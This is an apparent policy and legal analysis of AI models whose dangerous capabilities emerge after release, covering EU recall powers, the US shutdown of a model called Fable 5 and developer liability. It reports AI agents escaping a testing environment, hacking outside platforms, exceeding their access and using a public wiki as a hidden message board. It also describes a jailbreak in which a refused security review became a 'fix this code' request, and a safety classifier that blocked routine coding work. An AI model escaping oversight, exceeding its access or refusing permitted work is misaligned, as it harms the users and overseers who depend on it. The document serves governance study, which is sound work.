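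A duty to report harmful capabilities gives developers a reason to learn less about their models. A careful company attracts the regulator's attention by reporting what it finds, while a competitor that never re-tests its model has nothing to report. The duty therefore works well only if developers are also required to look for such capabilities.

### The EU's power to recall a model

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In EU product law, withdrawal generally stops further supply, while recall also covers products that customers already have. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, both amount to switching it off. Recalling an open-weight model would achieve little, because the developer cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

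Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to reduce risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article does not repeat that condition for a recall, the harshest measure, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, it sets a looser condition for a recall than for risk reduction, though a court would surely expect strong reasons for a recall. Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make promises the provider offers there legally binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine.

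Providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product safety checks, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. An authority must state its reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply, although it can act first in an emergency. This is much slower than what happened to Fable 5, but a company would at least know what it had to answer.

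The European Commission has so far preferred technical discussions with providers. Its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them its first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where they are not enough. Limited resources are part of the reason. When the powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that supervision of general-purpose models should have at least 160 staff by 2030.

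The first real test came from AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) rather than from users. In one of two incidents in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, traces what followed:

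- The AI Office's first formal requests for information, in late August, went to more than 30 providers, mostly ones it was not already talking to informally.
- On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report.
- On 11 September outside researchers published details of an attack by OpenAI agents in May on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. On the same day a Commission spokesman said publicly that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models.

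The spokesman would not say when OpenAI's report had arrived. The date matters because, according to press reports that Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before confirming it. Outsiders made the RubyGems attack public, about four months after it happened. A regulator that depends on developers to report their own incidents may wait a long time, as Benifei complained after the Hugging Face attack.

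By mid-October the AI Office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient and had sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, adds that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The dispute probably matters most for the OpenAI agent, which escaped during testing, because much of the Act applies only to models on the market.

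In November the Commission asked for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Researchers and campaigners wrote to EU leaders urging them to take every available step, up to removal from the market. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and that formal investigations could open that month.

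Four months is understandable for a new regulator dealing with a disputed law, but it would be far too long to respond to a jailbreak that attackers were already using.

### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had told the government the date several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

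Amazon's researchers were meanwhile testing Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed their report at Anthropic's request and described the experiment in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

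Asking a model to fix code can help an attacker as well as a defender. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. A script that checks a repair may also show how to exploit unrepaired software. Anthropic reports that in one case the model produced code demonstrating an exploit.

Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *The week that changed AI*. Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios.

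The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a national security threat but offering no details. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that, according to White House adviser David Sacks, officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused. Amodei reportedly argued that the jailbreak was narrow.

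The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required government approval before Anthropic made Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

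Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, but two days later a deal was reportedly being worked out. Anthropic trained the new classifier described earlier, and the government's testing centre examined the safeguards. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline.

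### What the government feared

The administration never published its evidence, so its reasons have to be inferred from officials' remarks and unnamed sources. It had received a warning from Amazon, a credible partner that had little reason to exaggerate because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown. One official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none had reached the level of Mythos.

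That remark is a partial answer to Anthropic's main defence, that weaker models could find the same flaws. The Amazon report showed only what its researchers had obtained, and officials could not know on Friday how much more the same bypass might produce. When a bypass works on a very capable model, a modest first result does not prove that later results will be modest.

Officials also had motives less closely related to the bypass. They thought Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before the launch. The agency was unhappy with the growing list of organisations with access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic's source said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when asked.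 Nolan also mentions a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak. No evidence for this has appeared, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

Some observers thought the order reflected a grudge, because earlier in 2026 the administration had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. Sacks denied any connection. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, cites the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps presenting its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

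### What independent experts made of it

Moussouris thought that the order was misguided and that the researchers had not really bypassed anything. In her view, asking a model to fix code is the most valuable thing a defender can do with it, and blocking such requests would make the model worse at defence. Attackers would use other models instead, including open-weight ones beyond the reach of American law.

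Anthropic chose her as a reviewer and sent her the report privately, so her assessment warrants some caution. But she has relevant experience on both sides, since she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and helped renegotiate an international agreement on controlling hacking software. Her account of the experiment was also specific and consistent with Anthropic's finding that every other model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. An official objected that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", but that is irrelevant to whether she was right.

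About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the Amazon paper, so the letter is weak evidence about the bypass. It is better evidence that other models could already do similar work, because the signatories used those models every day.

Moussouris's prediction about the repair was about half right. The new classifier blocked the technique almost every time, but it also interrupted routine coding and debugging more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that this harmed the organisations least likely to qualify for Mythos. Neither she nor Anthropic gave figures for how often these interruptions happened, so it is hard to say whether the repair did more good than harm. If the original bypass was as harmless as Anthropic claimed,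 the repair may well have done net harm.

### Where the order was badly designed

Anthropic called the bypass minor and government officials called it a national security threat, but they had no agreed test of severity that could have settled the matter over a weekend. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale came only afterwards. They also had no agreed reviewer. A panel chosen in advance could have read Amazon's report on Friday without questions about its members' politics.

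The nationality rule suited the problem poorly. It let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak while barring a British hospital from using the model at all. It also shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, including any who might have helped with the repair. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that such a rule also covers automated systems that pass requests to a model, so checking who logs in would not be enough. The order, nominally about foreigners, therefore led to a total shutdown.

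The government could have issued a narrower order. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic could have been asked to send all security-related coding requests to that model until it had fixed the bypass. Some security work would have suffered, but most users would not have noticed the change.

No published procedure set out what Anthropic had to prove to get the controls lifted or how soon officials had to answer. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and the company had by then received only verbal evidence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed the underlying powers for publicly available AI services. No court has tested this argument, because the government lifted the controls first.

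The lack of a procedure can also discourage people from reporting problems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. The same is probably true of outside researchers. Amazon's warning helped take a product used by hundreds of millions of people off the market for 19 days, so the next company to find a small flaw in a partner's model may keep quiet. That would seriously harm a system that relies on early reports.

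### When a fast, blunt power makes sense

Governments may still be right to act on weak evidence, because they can reverse a suspension but not a successful attack on a power grid. Even Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who criticised the order, accepted that restrictions might sometimes be justified but wanted Congress to set clear rules for them, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

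Suppose that a shutdown costs society $20 million a day, and that a serious jailbreak would cause $1 billion of harm a day. If p is the probability that the jailbreak is serious, suspending the model is worthwhile when

p × $1 billion > $20 million, or p > 2%

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks on Friday night that there is a 10% chance of a serious jailbreak. The official should suspend the model. If testers then try the technique on other models over the weekend, find that those models can do the same things, and lower the estimate to 0.5%, then by the same calculation the model should go back online on Monday. The argument for acting on weak evidence therefore justifies the first few days of a suspension much better than the third week.

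This calculation must also count only the harm that the suspension prevents. If attackers can get the same help from another model, switching off Fable 5 prevents very little harm, however well the jailbreak works. Officials could have checked this for the Amazon examples within a day or two by giving the same code to publicly available models. Checking how far the jailbreak worked beyond those examples would have taken longer, and may justify part of the delay.

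An emergency power could therefore be fast and blunt at first, as long as it expired quickly. For instance, officials could suspend a model or one of its functions for 72 hours if they had a credible report and gave a short written reason. To extend the suspension, they would have to present independent testers' findings and state what the developer must fix. These rules would have let the government act on 12 June but made it much harder to keep the controls in place until 30 June without explanation.

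The main risk is that officials would renew suspensions automatically, because nobody wants to be blamed for an attack that happens after a model is reinstated. A right to a quick appeal would help, though judges are likely to defer to the government on national security.

### What Anthropic promised afterwards

When Anthropic announced the model's return, it also made several commitments to the government:

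- It would give officials expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's own staff helping the evaluators.
- It would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the relevant officials, and share new safeguards so that they could test them.
- It would set up dedicated teams and provide computing power for joint research.
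- It would work with the government and competitors towards a common but voluntary standard for security and testing.

It also opened a programme for researchers to submit suspected jailbreaks and began creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

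The second commitment partly fills the gap in the reporting laws, because it covers a significant jailbreak even if nobody has been harmed. It would probably have covered a more serious version of the Amazon finding, which none of the incident-reporting laws would have covered. But "quickly" sets no specific deadline, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant. The government made no matching public promise about how it would treat the next report. Anthropic asked for the rules to become law and apply equally to its competitors.

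### What monitoring costs in privacy

A developer can investigate late discoveries only if it has kept some record of what people did with the model. Anthropic retains customer data for Fable 5 for 30 days, so when somebody reports a new jailbreak, the company can check who else has used it. It reviewed recent use in this way after Pliny's claim.

The drawback is that the company stores everybody's conversations to find a few attackers. People ask chatbots about illnesses, divorces and unpublished inventions. Businesses send them source code and clients' documents, and some, such as law firms and hospitals, have their own duties of confidentiality. Anthropic admits that the policy has real downsides with customers.

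Monitoring also produces a large number of false alarms. Suppose that users have 100 million conversations a day and that 1,000 of them are part of an attack. A monitoring system that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent conversations will flag

900 + 0.001 × 99,999,000 ≈ 100,900 conversations

Fewer than 1% of these conversations are from attackers. To find the 900 that are, staff would have to read about 100,000 innocent people's conversations every day. A second automated check could greatly reduce that number, but it might miss more attacks.

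Hackers may also steal stored data, and courts can demand it. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. Such an order can override a promise to delete data after 30 days.

Keeping the data for longer would help investigators find more misuse. If records are deleted after 30 days and someone reports a jailbreak 40 days after its first use, the earliest records are already gone. But each extra month probably helps less than the last, because most investigations start with recent activity, while the amount of stored data grows in proportion to the retention period. Thirty days seems a reasonable compromise for a model as capable as Fable 5, but hard to justify for a weak model that could not help an attacker much.

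A law that requires monitoring should therefore also limit it. It could base how long developers keep conversations on the model's measured danger, restrict searches to security purposes, require a record each time an employee opens a conversation, and let developers keep flagged material after deleting the rest. Even with these limits, some customers will move to open-weight models they can run privately. Most will have good reasons, but attackers can do the same, and no developer will be monitoring them.

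## Liability for harms nobody foresaw at release

When testing and monitoring have failed and somebody is hurt, a court may have to decide whether the developer must pay. In one invented case, a company releases a hosted model in January 2027 after testing it as thoroughly as any company in the industry. In May a researcher tells the company that, with a newly published scaffold, the model can break into the software that controls hospital equipment. A criminal uses the same method to attack a hospital, and a patient is seriously injured. The criminal has disappeared, so the patient sues the developer.

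The likely answer depends on whether the attack came in April, before the researcher's report, or in June, after it.

| Law | Attack in April | Attack in June |
|---|---|---|
| US negligence law | Developer probably doesn't pay | Probably pays if it could have blocked the method in time |
| US product liability law | Unclear, and varies between states | Somewhat more likely to pay |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Pays only if the model counts as defective and the defect was discoverable | Pays if the model counts as defective |

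### Negligence

Negligence means harming somebody by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused the injury.

In the United States, judges in each state have developed most negligence law. The duty of care is the easiest element of a negligence claim to establish. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The patient therefore doesn't need to have been a customer.

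Foreseeability is harder to settle because it depends on how precisely one describes the harm. Many people foresaw that somebody would use a language model to attack a hospital, even though nobody foresaw that this model could attack this equipment. Courts usually ask about the general kind of harm rather than the exact sequence of events, which helps the patient. Developers' own publications can help too. OpenAI has written that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, so it could hardly tell a jury that a jailbreak came as a surprise. Using such statements as evidence penalises candour a little, but a company that had kept quiet would face the same expert witnesses. The patient would have a weaker case if no one in the field had suggested the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable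 because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay.

Next comes breach. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, recall a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. American judges later expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

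B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of a loss that the precaution would have prevented. Suppose that the attack would cause $300 million of harm. Before release, another month of testing would have cost $20 million and had a 1 in 50 chance of revealing the capability. At most, it would have prevented an expected loss of

1/50 × $300 million = $6 million

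Leaving it out was therefore reasonable. After the researcher's report, the developer could block the method with a new classifier for $5 million. Even if the chance of an attack is only 1 in 10, the expected loss is $30 million, far more than the classifier would cost, so leaving the method unblocked is negligent. These figures are invented, and juries rarely do such calculations, but the reasoning explains why the developer would probably win the April case and lose the June one.

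A developer that did not foresee a harm at release could still be found liable in some cases. An inexpensive test could have caught GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's editing of photos to undress women, so a jury could find it unreasonable to have released either model without one. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts treat a failure to follow safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, while obeying the rules is usually necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards therefore already have some legal force.

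In *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), law professor Gabriel Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques. He thinks they are much less likely to ask whether the company should have released such a capable model at all. He compares AI developers to drivers. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. If he is right, negligence law encourages developers to run the usual tests but gives them little reason to worry about harms those tests miss.

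### The criminal in between

The developer will also argue that the criminal caused the injury. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, under the modern approach a third party's misuse relieves the defendant of responsibility only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Some courts have nevertheless protected gun manufacturers from liability for crimes the manufacturers could easily foresee, partly because the courts thought such liability would be bad for society or hard to administer. States could similarly disagree about whether to protect AI developers.

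OpenAI is already using a version of this defence. A woman is suing it over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. This argument concerns what OpenAI knew about a person, not about a capability. A developer can know that its model can help plan an attack without knowing which users will ask. In the hospital case, the developer knew about neither the criminal nor the method in April. In June it still did not know who the criminal was, but it knew about the method and could have blocked it for everyone.

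The patient must also show that the attacker used this particular model. That may be impossible without the developer's records. The organisations attacked through Claude Code in 2025, for example, could not see that an AI model was involved. A court can order a developer to hand over chat logs, but the logs may no longer exist if the developer deletes them after 30 days and the patient sues a year later.

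### Product liability

Product liability focuses more on the product's condition than on the maker's conduct. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mix of strict liability, which applies however careful the defendant was, and rules much closer to negligence. The mix varies by state.

First, the model has to count as a product. In 2024 software usually did not, unless it was part of a physical object, but courts have since become more willing to consider claims that it does. The patient would then have to identify a defect. American law recognises three kinds: a manufacturing defect, in which one item differs from its design; a design defect; and a failure to warn. Every copy of the hospital model works as designed, so the patient could not show a manufacturing defect.

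In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The patient could point to a classifier that blocks attacks on industrial software. But the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that this analysis fits badly when nobody can trace a harmful output to specific programming. Plaintiffs will probably focus on missing safeguards, which are easier to identify than a flaw in billions of parameters.

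The developer would argue that when it released the model, nobody knew of the danger or had a practical way to prevent it. The strength of this "state-of-the-art" argument depends on the state. In 1982 New Jersey's highest court refused to let asbestos companies argue that the danger had been unknowable, though it soon limited that ruling to the facts of that case. California's supreme court decided in 1991 that a maker has to warn only of risks that were known or could have been known from the best science available at the time. But California also lets juries find some designs defective because the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which leaves less room for the argument. Under that test, the hospital patient would have to explain what an ordinary consumer expects of a model used by a criminal, which may be an odd question for a jury.

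### What changes when the developer finds out

A maker's responsibilities can continue after the sale. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many US courts follow, says that a seller should warn after the sale if a reasonable person would do so, which requires four things:

1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
2. It can identify the people who need a warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
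3. It can reach them, and they can act on the warning.
4. The risk is serious enough to justify the effort.

This rule works well for a car with faulty brakes but badly for a model that helps criminals, because a public warning could teach the method to customers who would exploit it. A warning would be more useful to hospitals and the companies that make their equipment, most of which have never bought anything from the developer. A sensible court would probably accept a confidential warning to them, together with a fix. The Institute's rule imposes no general duty to recall a product unless the government orders it, but a California jury can find a company negligent for failing to recall a product that a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled.

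For a hosted model, the distinction between a sale and a continuing service matters more than any duty to warn, because the developer supplies the model afresh with every answer. From the day a dangerous flaw is reported, the developer is knowingly operating a service with that flaw, and a jury would judge its behaviour on each later day by what it knew then. It still gets a reasonable time to respond. Lawyers could argue about how long that is by citing OpenAI's quick correction of GPT-4o and X's much slower restriction of Grok.

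A report of abuse can change a company's position, as a stalking case against OpenAI shows. A woman sued the company in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions and written false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. According to the complaint, an automated safety flag led OpenAI to deactivate his account in August 2025, and a human reviewer then restored it (eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*). In November she submitted a notice of abuse, which OpenAI allegedly called "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing further about (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers the man's chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked,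 Judge Says*).

These are allegations, and the order did not decide who was liable. But if they are true, OpenAI could not easily argue that the danger was still unforeseeable after November. The same would apply to our developer after May, and its incident reports to regulators could help prove when it knew.

Liability depends on what a developer should have known as well as what it did know, which partly removes the incentive to stay ignorant of a model's harmful capabilities. If its competitors re-test their models every few months, a developer that stops looking for such capabilities may be negligent for that reason alone. Repairing a model also carries less legal risk than companies may think, because federal courts do not let a plaintiff use a repair made after an injury as proof that the original product was defective.

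The developer of an open-weight model cannot block the method in copies already downloaded. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically decline to impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities once a dangerous object has left the maker's possession. The discovery would therefore change the developer's legal position less, even though the danger to the public may be greater. The patient's best argument would concern the original decision to publish the weights, which everyone knew was irreversible.

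### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) rewrites its product liability law for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must adopt it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules cover the hospital model, but models released in 2025 and most of 2026 generally remain under a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product.

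Software, including software used over the internet, now clearly counts as a product under the EU's Product Liability Directive. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) cites a recital that treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect a hobbyist but probably not a company that publishes model weights to win customers.

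The injured patient can claim compensation because the directive covers death, personal injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover the hospital's lost income. The patient need not prove negligence, but must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. EUbusiness reports that the new rules lighten this burden where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A court may then presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. It can also order the developer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the developer refuses or has broken mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.

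The most uncertain question is whether the model is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the directive, courts must consider foreseeable use and a product's ability to acquire new features after release. A manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act contributed to the damage, so the criminal's role would not help the developer once the patient had proved a defect. But the developer would argue that its model, like a kitchen knife, is not defective just because somebody can use it to hurt a person. The patient would have to show that people are entitled to expect safeguards against such attacks. That expectation seems reasonable because every leading developer advertises such safeguards, but no court has yet applied the new law to a case like this. The developer might also rely on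 a recital under which information is not a product.

One of the developer's two main defences against liability for a defective model is that the defect did not exist at release. This defence is unavailable if the defect results from the developer's software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as that cause was within the developer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a hosted model is under its developer's control for as long as the service runs. The developer of an open-weight model can publish an update but cannot make anyone install it, and the courts will have to decide whether that counts as control.

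The other is the development risk defence, which frees a producer from liability if the state of knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test uses the most advanced knowledge available, so what this developer knew is irrelevant. If the model could attack hospitals given only a large token budget, the defence would very likely fail even in April 2027, because AISI had published evidence for that effect a year earlier. The defence is much stronger if the attack needed a kind of scaffold that nobody had yet invented.

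For late discovery, the most important part of the directive is probably the period this defence covers. Under the 1985 directive, all that mattered was what was discoverable when the product went into circulation. Under the new one, what becomes discoverable while the manufacturer keeps control of the product also matters. On the most natural reading, the developer loses the defence once the researcher reports the problem in May, and is liable for a June attack even if its staff are working day and night on a fix. That is harsher than negligence law, which would allow a reasonable time for the repair, and it gives a developer a strong reason to restrict the model first and repair it afterwards.

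Member states may restrict the defence. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. The new directive lets countries keep such exclusions and add new ones for specific categories of product, if the new ones are proportionate and serve the public interest. A developer facing a Finnish claim might therefore have to pay for a defect that no one could have found, but would escape the same claim in a country that allows the defence. A country could try to create a category for the most capable AI models, which would attract victims to its courts and perhaps make developers slower to launch there.

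A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault, including businesses such as the hospital. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused an AI system's output. Kierans and colleagues record that the EU abandoned it in early 2025. The hospital must now rely on national negligence laws, which differ from country to country, and it may struggle to prove what happened inside the model.

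### What American courts have decided

The best-known American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app rather than "ideas or expressions within the app" (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The alleged defects included the lack of age checks. In the hospital patient's case, the natural equivalent would be a missing classifier.

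The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because Google had allegedly built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. A company that sells access to a model could therefore face claims over an app that somebody else built with it. The law professor Eric Goldman objects, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that this could push model makers to stop letting outsiders build on their models. He also thinks the line between an app's defects and its expression is illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app tells people. This second criticism is strong for a chatbot that encourages suicide but weaker for a model that attacks a computer network, because such an attack is much closer to conduct than to speech.

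The ruling offers little guidance on unforeseen behaviour. Judge Conway found that the companies could owe a duty of care because the complaint repeatedly alleged that they had known the risks, including that Google employees had raised concerns as early as 2021. A developer that had tested properly and received no warning could reasonably argue that its case was different. The judge was also deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. No jury heard the evidence, because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the agreement in principle covered several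 similar suits.

*Raine v. OpenAI* may get further. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI replied that his own misuse of the product had caused his death (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025). In February 2026 an order in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought this and other Californian suits, twelve at first, before one court (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In August the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The coordinated cases are still at an early stage and do not appear to have produced a ruling on liability.

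Other suits involve victims who were not the user, as in the hospital case. A federal judge has allowed a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself to continue alongside a similar state case, though the ruling Courthouse News describes was purely procedural. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT gave a woman in North Carolina a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband. In both suits, the plaintiffs allege long conversations that the company could have noticed, and neither suit depends on a capability that nobody foresaw.

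On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the suits cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face incident, and that Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. Of these claims, Iowa's probably comes closest to covering behaviour the developer did not expect. A deception claim focuses on what a company told the public rather than what it could have predicted, so a developer that says "our tests found no such ability" is less exposed to such a claim than one that says "this model is safe".

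Legislators could settle some of these questions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. That would settle whether the hospital model is a product, but courts would still have to decide what its developer ought to have discovered. A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

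### Weil's proposal: make the developer pay anyway

Weil wants strict liability to apply more widely. He argues that regulators have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, which nobody does, whereas liability adjusts to the harm that occurs. A developer that expects to pay for every injury has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed. This makes strict liability an attractive response to harmful capabilities discovered after release, because a developer could no longer avoid liability by running only the tests a court would consider reasonable.

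He helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would apply the idea to AI agents. In his example, a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The victims could recover from the developer by showing that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. They would not have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken.

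The bill fills a gap by covering models that misbehave on their own, but it leaves deliberate misuse to ordinary negligence law. It would not help the hospital patient, because the criminal intended the attack.

Weil's 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* goes further. Some harms would be so large that no company or insurer could pay for them, so the threat of ordinary damages cannot deter them fully. His solution is to add punitive damages to smaller cases in which the developer ran the risk of a catastrophe and was lucky. Suppose that a release carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million. If the same flaw has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident that ends in court, the court would have to add

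$100 million / 0.1 = $1 billion

to the damages in that accident for the developer to bear the full risk on average.

The logic is sound, but the numbers would be very hard to establish. A jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, caused by a capability that nobody knew about until recently. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the patient received $5 million in compensation, an extra $1 billion would be 200 times as much. American law also normally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, so a developer that had tested carefully would probably not owe them.

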